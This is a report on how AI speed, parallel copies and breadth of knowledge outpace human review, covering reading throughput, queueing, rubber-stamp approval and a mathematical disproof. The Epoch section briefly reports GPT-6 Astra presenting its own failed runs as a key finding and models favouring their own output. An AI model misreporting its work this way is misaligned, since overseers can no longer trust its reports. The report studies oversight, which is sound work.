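# AI systems that work faster and know more than any one person, and what this means for human oversight

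## What it means for an AI system to be faster and broader than a person

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. It learns which piece is likely to come next from an enormous body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a programmer's terminal to carry out tasks in many steps without a person dictating each one. As of late 2026, AI systems write software, prove theorems, make music, and draft legal and medical documents, often much faster than people can.

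The people responsible for what an AI system does have to check its work, which is hard when the work arrives faster than anyone can read it or draws on more fields than any one checker knows. Three properties with separate origins cause this difficulty. Serial speed is how fast one running copy of a model produces output or takes actions. Parallel copies are many instances of the same model working at the same time. Breadth is the range of fields in which one system has working knowledge, as distinct from how good it is in any one of them.

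### Serial speed

Models process text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rough rule that 100 tokens of English make about 75 words. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes a thousand steps, and no step can begin until the previous one has finished (Jin, 2026, *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*).

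How long does a step take? *Trees from Marginals* (2026) approximates it as the larger of two quantities:

step time = max (arithmetic needed ÷ arithmetic speed, data moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Most of the data moved is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which the chip has to fetch from memory at every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes, running on an Nvidia A100, an older chip that moves 2 terabytes a second. Fetching the weights takes 0.07 seconds, which allows about 14 tokens a second. The arithmetic would take less than half a thousandth of a second, so the chip's processing units are idle more than 99% of the time.

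Engineers have several ways around this. In speculative decoding, a small, quick model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that this can halve the time per token at no extra cost. Another way is to avoid moving the weights. The chip maker Cerebras builds chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of memory, and Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, explains that the weights stay on the chips while the tokens flow through. But by the rule of thumb in *Inference economics of language models*, serving speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs at about half the speed.

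The strongest models are not especially fast by the standards of computers. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 45 to 49 tokens a second (*GPT-6 Astra*) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 55 to 69 (*Claude Fable 5.1*). Both models date from September 2026 and already have successors. Weaker models can be faster. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 reaches 141 tokens a second when it answers without reasoning first, but in that mode it gets less than half of Fable's score on a combined index of ability (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2*). At the top end, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed, for a small group of customers.

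A model's token speed does not by itself determine how quickly it finishes a task. GPT-6 Astra generates tokens at nearly the same rate at every effort setting, yet Artificial Analysis found that it took 3.1 minutes per test task at the lowest setting and 19.2 at the highest, where it also scored best. When Cerebras timed GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of professional tasks, Ultrafast finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard service, well short of the 14-fold increase in token speed. Presumably much of the remaining time goes to steps that faster token generation does not shorten, such as waiting for a program to run.

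### Parallel copies

Unlike an experienced engineer, a model can be copied. Its weights are a file that an operator can load onto as many machines as the budget allows, and every copy starts with everything the original learned in training.

Even one machine can run many copies, in the sense that matters here. Since the chip spends nearly all its time fetching weights, it may as well use each fetch for many users. *Trees from Marginals* describes this practice, batching: decoding many sequences in parallel adds arithmetic but leaves the traffic in weights unchanged. In the A100 example, 64 streams would need about 0.03 seconds of arithmetic per step, still less than the 0.07 seconds the fetch takes anyway. On those figures the arithmetic catches up only at about 156 streams. (The sum leaves out the memory that each stream needs for its own text, which in practice bites sooner.)

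Copies and serial speed compete for the same hardware. In one set of figures in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, going from 32 streams to 128 raised total output by a third, but the time to finish a batch tripled from 15 seconds to 45. An operator can also accept a higher cost per token to make each copy faster, but the time signals take to travel between chips limits the gain. Without that delay, according to *Inference economics of language models*, each doubling of the cost per token could quadruple serial speed, without limit. A developer who wants a hundred times the output will therefore run more copies, since nobody can sell a copy that is a hundred times as fast.

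Running many copies of an AI system helps most when a job can be split into parts. A thousand copies can each examine a different file in a software project, but they can't speed up a chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the one before. The copies also share any blind spots the original has.

### Breadth

Breadth comes from training. Developers gather text from the web, books, scientific papers and program code, and adjust one set of weights until it predicts that text well. Generation is slow because the model has to produce each token before it can move on to the next, but training text already exists in full, so the standard architecture can process all its positions at once. This makes it practical to train on more writing than a person could read in many lifetimes. The same weights then contain some knowledge of contract law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar.

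Er describes Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of 2,500 questions in fields such as chemistry, economics and literature that, as a rule, only people with doctorates can answer. The vendor Cerebras reports that, by its own timings, GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast completed the exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes, an average of 16 seconds a question, with accuracy comparable to that of Claude Fable 5, which needed more than three days. No person could expect to do well on the whole exam, however long they took.

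A system can have a broader range than any living person and still be worse than specialists in their own fields. Suppose a system is as good as a capable junior doctor in every branch of medicine and as good as a junior lawyer in every branch of law. A senior cardiologist would still find mistakes in its cardiology, and a tax barrister would find them in its tax advice. Overall scores hide these weaknesses. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was rated 1861 on a test of real-world work tasks on which the human baseline is 1000. On the usual chess scale, a gap of that size means the higher-rated side should win about 99 comparisons in 100. But the rating pools many kinds of task, and the baseline does not represent the best specialist in each.

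This unevenness makes supervision awkward. There is usually someone who could catch a given error, but each part of the output needs a different person.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between three ways in which a hypothetical system might far surpass people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, adds that such a system is at least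 as fast as a human mind.

Serial speed is an everyday version of what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, and running parallel copies is an everyday version of collective superintelligence. Bostrom has no separate category for breadth. It most resembles the collective form, since a large university also has breadth, though spread over thousands of people. This report is mainly about speed and collective advantages at levels that already exist. Oversight becomes difficult well before quality superintelligence, because a system could produce far too many pages for people to check, even if some competent person could check any one of them.

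In terms of what is computable, a "qualitatively" superior mind is only a faster one, because a person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out the steps of any computer program. But someone working through a billion steps by hand might not understand what they add up to, and would die long before finishing. A supervisor who has only an afternoon is in much the same position whether a result needs ten years of study or a kind of insight that no human has.

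### What human oversight consists of

Human oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does, understand it, judge it, and intervene to stop, correct or reverse it. Definitions in the research literature differ more in wording than in substance, and these four parts cover them. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) describes oversight as the capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also lists validating and overriding.

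When a hospital system proposes a drug dose, the pharmacist has to see the proposal on a screen with the facts about the patient, understand what it rests on, judge whether it is right for this patient, and be able to block it before a nurse gives the drug. If she can't do one of these, the others achieve little. Running many copies of the system produces more proposals than she can look at. High serial speed makes it harder for her to intervene, because the nurse may already have given the drug. Breadth makes the proposals harder for her to understand and judge.

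Some requirements concern the person more than the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) discusses an account in which an overseer is effective only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change what happens, and epistemic access is the ability to know what is going on. A pharmacist who is too exhausted to act on her doubts lacks self-control, and one who only wants to clear the queue by five lacks fitting intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that oversight has to be deliberate, that several people or organisations may share it, and that it should also reduce the risks of human intervention, such as a supervisor overriding correct doses.

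### Approving, watching and auditing

How much an AI system's speed matters depends on the overseer's position in the process. An overseer who must approve each step before it takes effect is usually described as "in the loop". One who watches a system that runs by itself, and may interrupt it, is "on the loop". An auditor reads the records afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places auditing within a wider role, "over the loop", in which people set the objectives and review overall performance. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studied a small example of auditing, in which tutors read logs of students' conversations with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers.

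Approving, watching and auditing an AI system each have a weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, approval "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". People watching a system become less vigilant over time, and they need a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. Auditors can handle large volumes, but they find harm to individuals late, and they need a record of what the system did rather than what it predicted.

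That book treats approval as the strongest and slowest of the three forms of control. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) disputes the ranking. It describes an approver as a necessary link in the causal chain that produces the decision, like a second key on a safe. It defines an overseer as someone outside that chain who is prepared to monitor it and can step in to reduce the risk. On this view, clicking "approve" does not by itself make anyone an overseer, and someone who can actually monitor the system may protect people better than an approver who approves decisions without examining them. The two views are compatible if approval is strongest only when the approver has time to examine the decision.

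### An illustration: how many people it takes just to read the output

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, with most between 175 and 300. Claude Fable 5.1 produces 62 tokens a second, which is 3,720 tokens or about 2,800 words a minute. Keeping up with one copy would take nearly 12 people reading at the average speed without a pause. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds.

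| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Readers for one copy | Readers for 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (highest effort) | 45 | 2,025 | 8.5 | 850 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 2,790 | 11.7 | 1,170 |
| GLM-5.2 (without reasoning) | 141 | 6,345 | 27 | 2,670 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (maximum) | 750 | 33,750 | 142 | 14,200 |

This calculation is rough, and it could overstate or understate the amount to read. Output tokens include the internal reasoning that a model generates before it answers, which OpenAI counts and bills but does not show as answer text, so a person who reads only the answers has less to read. Measured speeds also vary with the time of day and the provider. However, the model can run all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40, so keeping up with one copy of Fable 5.1 in constant use would take about 49 full-time readers. Speed-reading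 would not close the gap. Brysbaert cites a review which concluded that people cannot read faster than 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding, and even at that speed two readers could not keep up with one copy while it runs.

The comparison so far covers only reading to understand the text. A team's review capacity, the amount of output it can properly check in a given time, depends more on looking things up, running the code and deciding whether claims are true. But reading alone is enough to show how the three positions differ. A lone approver who reads everything before approving it slows one copy of Fable 5.1 to about a twelfth of its speed. A lone watcher who lets it run misses more than nine-tenths of what it writes. An auditor faces the same amount of text afterwards and has to choose which parts to read.

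## How AI systems combine knowledge from different fields

Anyone who wants to discover something new first has to learn what others have already found, and this takes longer as discoveries pile up. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”*, the economist Jones (2008) argues that people can respond to this burden by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for original work, or by learning a narrower subject and relying on colleagues for the rest.

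American patent records suggest that inventors came to start later and specialise more. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 by the end of the century. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, though Jones could find birth dates for only a quarter of them, and those were not a random sample. People who invented alone also became less likely to switch fields between patents. In fields where patents build on more earlier work, inventors specialised more and worked in bigger teams, but they started at about the same age as everyone else. Jones's explanation is that few people will enter a field that takes many more years of study for the same income, so where there is more to learn, each person learns a smaller share of it.

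Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and he was possibly the only person in the world who could have done it.

A team like that can form only if somebody knows that the missing piece exists and who has it. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described a case where nobody seemed to. He noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. Another reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have viscous blood and sticky platelets. Together, the papers suggested that fish oil might help these patients, but the two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other, and apparently no one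 had published the suggestion. Swanson called such a connection undiscovered public knowledge, because anybody could have read both halves in a library. Three years later a small controlled trial by DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those who had it because of another disease.

Nobody knows how many connections of this kind remain to be found, but there are many pairs of specialities to search. A thousand specialities make 499,500 pairs, and a researcher who masters two specialities covers one pair.

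### What broad training changes

Jones points out that knowledge in a person's head, unlike a machine or a building, is hard to hand over, so each generation starts again from nearly nothing. Each copy of a language model already has what the original learned, and a model can learn number theory without giving up geometry to make time for it.

A model can bring distant knowledge to a problem by using what it retained from training or by searching for papers and reading them while it works. In either case, it must also recognize which facts belong together. Most of those half a million pairs are presumably useless, so a system that proposes connections freely will propose many bad ones. A mathematical result from 2026 is a good example of this process because experts could check it in full and have written about how it came about.

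### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points in the plane. The general-purpose model had no special training for mathematics and worked without human help once it had the problem. AI systems have since found other notable theorems.

The problem is easy to state. If you place *n* points on a flat surface, how many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős, who posed the question in 1946, found a cleverer way to use the grid, which is to pick a longer distance that recurs in many directions. On a grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edges has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each of those sums works in eight directions. Shrink the whole grid by a factor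 of √65 and all these distances become 1, so that a very large grid has about 8*n* unit pairs. Larger, well-chosen numbers do better than 65, and the best choice gives roughly

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The best proven ceiling, from 1984, is much higher, at a constant times *n*^(4/3).

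The model proved that for infinitely many values of *n* there is an arrangement with at least *n*^(1 + δ) unit pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The original proof gives no value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that 0.014 works. The difference is too small to see in a drawing, since *n*^0.014 reaches 10 only when *n* is about 10^71. The result still disproves the conjecture, which was about what happens as *n* grows without limit.

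The new arrangements come from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary integers. Erdős's grid is already such a system if the point with coordinates *a* and *b* stands for the complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The grid points are then the Gaussian integers, which factor into primes much as whole numbers do. The model replaced them with the integers of much larger number fields. A number field consists of all the numbers you can get from the fractions and a root of some polynomial by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Its degree measures its size, and the field that contains the Gaussian integers has degree 2.

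*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shortened version of the argument. The integers of a suitable field of degree 2*f* form a regular lattice in a space with *f* complex coordinates. The proof needs many numbers in the field with absolute value 1, because adding such a number to a point moves the point by exactly one unit. To get them, the mathematicians take an ordinary prime (101 in their example) that splits into many factors in the field. The factors come in mirror-image pairs, and choosing one factor from each pair gives far more combinations than there are classes to sort them into. Many combinations must therefore fall into the same class, and comparing those produces the numbers of absolute value 1.

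The next step is to keep only the lattice points inside a bounded region and to flatten them onto a single plane. In the fields they use, a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has it in every coordinate, so the unit distances survive the flattening. Both counts grow exponentially with *f*:

number of points ≤ *B*^*f*, and 2 × number of unit pairs ≥ *A*^*f*.

Taking logarithms and dividing cancels *f*, so the logarithm of twice the number of pairs is at least (log *A* / log *B*) times the logarithm of the number of points. If *A* is larger than *B*, that ratio stays above 1 however large *f* becomes, which the conjecture ruled out.

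This requires infinitely many fields whose degree increases while *A* and *B* stay fixed. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s provides them, in what number theorists call infinite class field towers. Coding theorists and sphere-packing researchers had used these towers for years. They work in high-dimensional spaces, where a high-dimensional lattice is a natural tool, while the unit distance problem is about a flat plane.

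### How nine mathematicians checked and rewrote the proof

Two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew Golod and Shafarevich's construction. He wrote that he was soon convinced. He and eight other mathematicians outside the company then produced the shortened version. It is about four pages long, and a reader who has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory can follow it.

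The version by Alon and colleagues is simpler than the model's proof in several places. The model used many splitting primes at once, which required balancing their number against how much the lattice thins out as the field becomes more complicated. After reading the model's proof, Sawin realized that a single prime is enough. Alon and colleagues call this part of the original argument correct but unnecessarily subtle. They also connected the proof to earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar sorting argument for a different purpose, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built towers with infinitely many splitting primes, more than the proof needs. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, complains that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas like these.

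The nine did not all have the same background. Timothy Gowers says he doesn't know enough number theory to make a detailed assessment. Wood and Arul Shankar do, but they had never heard of the problem. Victor Wang thinks the checking went relatively smoothly because the argument was short, and that people might have been less willing to spend time on a longer one.

### Why did an AI find it?

Many strong mathematicians had worked on the problem, and the necessary number theory was decades old. The nine partly disagree about what the model had that people lacked.

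Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, lists four things that had to coincide. A good mathematician had to spend serious time on the conjecture, try to disprove it even though Erdős believed it, think that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to see that existing results would complete the disproof. Broad knowledge accounts for the fourth and perhaps helps with the third. The first two depend on patience and on what people think is worth trying.

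Sawin explains why the third was hard. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one larger field and take more and more points from it. Every such field gives the same growth rate as the grid, so there is no hint that a sequence of ever larger fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself, using fields of limited degree. He considered letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails after a lot of work. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can keep working on such approaches without being overwhelmed. His experience counts against explaining the result by breadth of knowledge alone, since he knew both the problem and the number theory and still didn't find the counterexample.

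Wood puts more weight on how people organise their work. She believes that if someone had brought together experts like the nine authors a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time the nine spent reading the model's. But nobody had a reason to bring them together. Swanson described a similar situation, in which the pieces were in print but no one was placed to join them. Wood's claim is impossible to test, and being told to look for a counterexample would itself have been a big help. Gowers admits that it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Litt makes the related point that a mathematician picks a few questions and thinks about them for years, while the best autonomous AI results have come from running a model through whole lists of problems. OpenAI found this proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems.

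Gowers and Shankar differ on how original the idea was. Gowers proposes to measure the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. For this proof, the first two hints would be to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction. Sawin suggested a third, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof about a related problem. On this view, AI has an advantage on a certain style of problem, though Gowers doubts that the advantage will stay confined to that style for long. Shankar is more impressed. He read the model's internal reasoning, or chain of thought, most of which was about building a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, and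 once it had reached the crucial one, it worked out the proof quite methodically. He concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

The two views are compatible, since an ingenious idea can have a short description. Shankar's account supports the view that breadth and persistence worked together, in that breadth gave the AI candidate ideas and persistence kept it trying them. A single success doesn't establish a success rate, and as Wood says, the result doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

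### Kosmos: combining papers with data

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes an AI system that takes a dataset and a broad research goal from a scientist and then works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks, and separate agents analyse the data or search the literature in parallel. The system adds summaries of their results to a shared store of findings, which it uses to plan the next cycle. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. The reading alone would take a scientist 375 hours, based on the developers' assumption that a human expert spends 15 minutes on each paper.

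At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of analysis. To see how reliable these reports are, Mitchener and colleagues extracted 102 statements from three of them and asked expert scientists to judge the statements without seeing the sources Kosmos had cited. The experts supported 79.4% of the statements overall.

| Kind of statement | Judged accurate | Counts that fit the percentage |
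|---|---|---|
| From data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| From the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The synthesis statements, in which Kosmos combined what it had read with what it had computed, were the least reliable. But there were only about 19 of them, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 77%. The true figure could be little better than one in three, or close to the figure for the other kinds of statement. If synthesis statements were as reliable as the rest, a gap this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. The weakness is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The 2% estimate also assumes that the statements are independent, which those from the same report are not, so one poor report could have pulled the figure down.

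In one case study, Kosmos drew a conclusion that went beyond the evidence. It analyzed measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled into a protective, torpor-like state. It correctly identified the main change, a shift in how cells recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and its numbers almost exactly matched an unpublished human analysis. But it also concluded that the cells were not making these building blocks from scratch. Determining whether they were would take measurements over time, and the data showed only how much of each chemical was present at one moment. A reader has to know the biochemistry to catch this, because checking the numbers would not reveal the problem.

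### How far does knowledge carry over?

A discovery is by definition missing from the training data, and so is a falsehood that the model makes up. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, argue that the two come from the same place. Their key quantity is the share of training examples that are monofacts, facts that occur exactly once. The reasoning resembles that of a naturalist who has caught many species only once and infers that many more are still out there. A model trained on data full of monofacts should leave more room for things it has not seen, some of them true. If a fraction γ of its plausible new guesses are true, it makes

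γ / (1 − γ)

discoveries for each false guess. At γ = 0.5 that is one for one, and at γ = 0.1 it is one discovery for every nine errors.

The researchers tested this on two fairly small open models, using training sets of equal size that ranged from no monofacts to only monofacts. In one task, the models had to name materials added to a database after the training data was collected. In the other, they had to find the single change to a stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity. More monofacts led to more correct answers in both tasks. They also led to more false guesses when the researchers tested one of the models on unseen materials from the same collection as the training data.

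Uzunoglu and colleagues next asked whether rare facts from genetics help a model find materials. A model trained on both subjects generally found more materials when the genetics data contained more monofacts, and at the top setting it slightly outperformed a model trained on materials alone. But a model trained only on the genetics task did far worse at finding materials, and the monofacts no longer made a difference. In this experiment, training on a second field helped a little but could not replace training on the field itself. The test was narrow because it counted only exact matches and used two subjects that have little in common. It also didn't examine whether a much larger model can adapt a method from one field to another, as OpenAI's model did.

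Transfer between fields seems to work better when they share some underlying structure. Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, reports early tests in which training on simulations of oceans or biological fluids improved a model's performance on aerodynamics or astrophysics, all of which involve moving fluids. Ho also points out that nobody has a rigorous way to measure how much a model carries over from one discipline to another. Ordinary language models mostly know what people have written down, and Ho notes that they never see the sensor readings and simulations that contain much scientific knowledge.

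AI models can struggle to act on their own ideas. The research group Epoch AI has been testing models on its own staff's work and grading them by the standard it applies to employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, which gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two met 65% of the requirements on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

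Newer models did better in November, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six tested met the employee standard. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and tended to stick with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious weakness in a system whose main strength is proposing many connections, because somebody has to pick out the good ones. Number theorists could check every step of the proof by OpenAI's model, so they didn't have to rely on the model's judgment. A research plan can't be checked that way, and a model that overrates its own plans is a poor judge of which to pursue.

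## Why checking falls behind production

Mathematicians could check the unit distance proof because it was short and nine capable people were willing to read it. For most AI output, checkers have to divide their attention among many items, such as program changes, draft contracts and claims in research reports. Let *G* be the number of items that arrive for checking each day, and let *H* be the review capacity, the number that the available people can properly check in a day.

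If an AI system produces *G* items a day and people can check only a smaller number, *H*, the backlog grows by *G* − *H* items a day unless people turn items away or check them less carefully. This happens even if the AI does excellent work, because checkers have to look at the good items to find out that they are good.

### Waits lengthen before capacity runs out

In the simplest model of a queue, items arrive at random moments, a reviewer takes them in order, and some take longer than others. The average time from an item's arrival to its verdict, in days, is then

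*W* = 1 / (*H* − *G*)

For a team that can check 24 items a day, the formula gives these figures:

| Items arriving per day (*G*) | Capacity in use | Average time to a verdict | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 1/12 of a day | 1 |
| 18 | 75% | 1/6 of a day | 3 |
| 22 | 92% | 1/2 a day | 11 |
| 23 | 96% | 1 day | 23 |

Going from 18 items to 22 adds less than a quarter to the work but triples the wait. Reviewers can't use quiet hours to check items that haven't arrived yet. When several items arrive together, the team can only clear the queue with spare capacity later, and a team working near its limit has little.

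The formula treats the whole team as a single very fast reviewer. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses the standard version for several reviewers who share one queue. For four reviewers who each check six items a day, that version gives 0.25 days at *G* = 18 and 0.58 days at *G* = 22. *SARC* points out that whoever decides which of an AI system's actions need a person's approval also sets the length of the queue, so they can't make that decision separately from staffing.

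Waits also depend on how much review times vary. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) gives an example in which a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour reviewing a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review and comes back as a long repair job. The average time per task is then 0.85 hours, so AI still saves time overall. But when tasks arrive at half the team's by-hand capacity, the paper's formula gives an average wait of 0.71 hours with AI and 0.55 without, because the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. AI shortens the wait only when tasks arrive at more than about 76% of that capacity.

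In the same illustration, AI lets the team complete at most 18% more tasks, however quickly it writes drafts, because the combined human time for review and repairs fell only from 60 minutes to 51.

### What an overloaded team can do

Suppose four reviewers each have three hours a day for reviewing, and a proper check takes 30 minutes. Together they can check 24 items a day. If 60 arrive in one day, at least 36 will not get a proper check that day.

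They can keep checking properly and let the other 36 items pile up each day. After five working days the backlog is 180 items, or seven and a half days' work, and it keeps growing. This delays the work and removes most of the benefit of fast production, since only 24 items a day leave the queue however many enter it.

They can also give each item 12 minutes. Every item gets a verdict the same day, but the reviewers miss more errors. Or they can check 24 items properly and let 36 through unread, which makes sense if they can tell in advance which items are risky.

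Good evidence on what happens when reviewers have less time comes from patents. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed American patent examiners through 1.4 million applications. The Patent Office gives examiners less time per application when it promotes them to a higher grade. For applications about artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at a junior grade to 23.4 at a senior one. As their time fell by about half, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, and their grant rate rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. The additional patents were probably worse than average, since owners renewed patents from promoted examiners less often and later patents cited them less.

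Senior examiners also work with less supervision, which could explain some of the change. But several promotions cut examiners' time without changing their supervision, and the researchers controlled for years of experience. For the comparison with AI, it probably matters more that an examiner has to grant a patent unless she can state a reason to refuse it. Running out of time therefore favours approval, as it would in any process that lets an item through unless somebody objects. The reviewers who go from 30 minutes to 12 lose a larger share of their time than these examiners did.

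Reviewers may also choose to check less, and for good reasons. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer examines a draft only if the chance that it contains an error is above

cost of an hour's delay to the queue ÷ (effectiveness of review × cost of an escaped error)

A longer queue makes review time scarcer, so a draft must be more likely to be wrong before it gets checked. In one worked case, a shift towards riskier drafts raises this threshold from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of being wrong would get checked before the shift but not after it.

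### The responsibility vacuum

When a reviewer approves a change that she had no time to understand, it is unclear who is responsible for it. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) examine this problem in software teams where AI agents write the code and a named person has to approve each change. They say a person has authority over a decision if she has the formal right to make it and the organisation treats her as the decision-maker. She has capacity if she can work out, in the time available, what the decision is based on, what it does and how it might go wrong. A responsibility vacuum arises when a decision has gone ahead and nobody had both authority and capacity. They apply the term only to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong.

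Romanchuk and Bondar claim that beyond some multiple of *H*, reviewers stop understanding what they approve, and approval becomes a ritual. In the example above, the team has 720 minutes a day. If a reviewer needs at least ten minutes to understand a change at all, the team reaches this point at 72 changes a day, or three times its capacity. They describe the shift as a phase transition, like water freezing, rather than a gradual loss of quality.

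The usual response to faulty software is to add more automated checks, which confirm, for example, that the program still builds and passes its existing tests. These checks don't show whether the tests are good enough or whether the change does what anyone wanted. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding checks can reduce how much code people inspect themselves. A row of green ticks is much quicker to read than code, so reviewers who are short of time look at the ticks instead. Eventually the team stops expecting reviewers to read the code, and its capacity to review code falls even though it has as many people as before.

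Romanchuk and Bondar give no data for this argument. They write that the threshold claim needs no calibration, and their examples are schematic. If *G* can grow without limit and *H* can't, *G* will eventually exceed any multiple of *H*, but we can't infer from this whether any real team has reached that point.

I̶t is also doubtful that understanding disappears so suddenly.

The patent examiners who had half the time still refused some applications, so their scrutiny had weakened but not disappeared. Overloaded reviewers also don't have to spread their time evenly. If they examine 24 of 60 changes properly, someone with authority understands 40% of the decisions, and the vacuum is limited to the other 60%.

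The argument about records is stronger. A recorded approval looks the same whether the reviewer read carefully or only glanced at the ticks. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology start-up, describes an engineer who reviewed changes by having an AI agent read them, checking the agent's findings against the actual files, and then deciding. The platform recorded only the approval. The study had only two respondents, and this engineer was more careful than the record showed, but someone investigating a failure could not have learned from the record how careful the review had been.

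### Why a firm might skip the check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, approach the gap through costs. For each task, they compare the cost of having an AI agent do it with the cost of having a person verify the result:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × accumulated knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ⁠÷ expert's experience

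Automation gets cheaper as computing power and knowledge grow. Verification changes more slowly, because experience takes years to build and some outcomes take years to appear. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, but an investor may wait a decade to find out whether a start-up succeeds. Experienced people can judge a result sooner, but they charge more. If their pay rises faster than their speed, hiring a better expert makes verification more expensive.

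The formula counts the entire wait because, according to Catalini and colleagues, the expert is answerable for the outcome all that time. An expert can check a ten-year investment without working on it for ten years, but is liable for it that long. The cost to verify is therefore partly a cost of carrying liability, and it can be high even when the inspection takes an hour.

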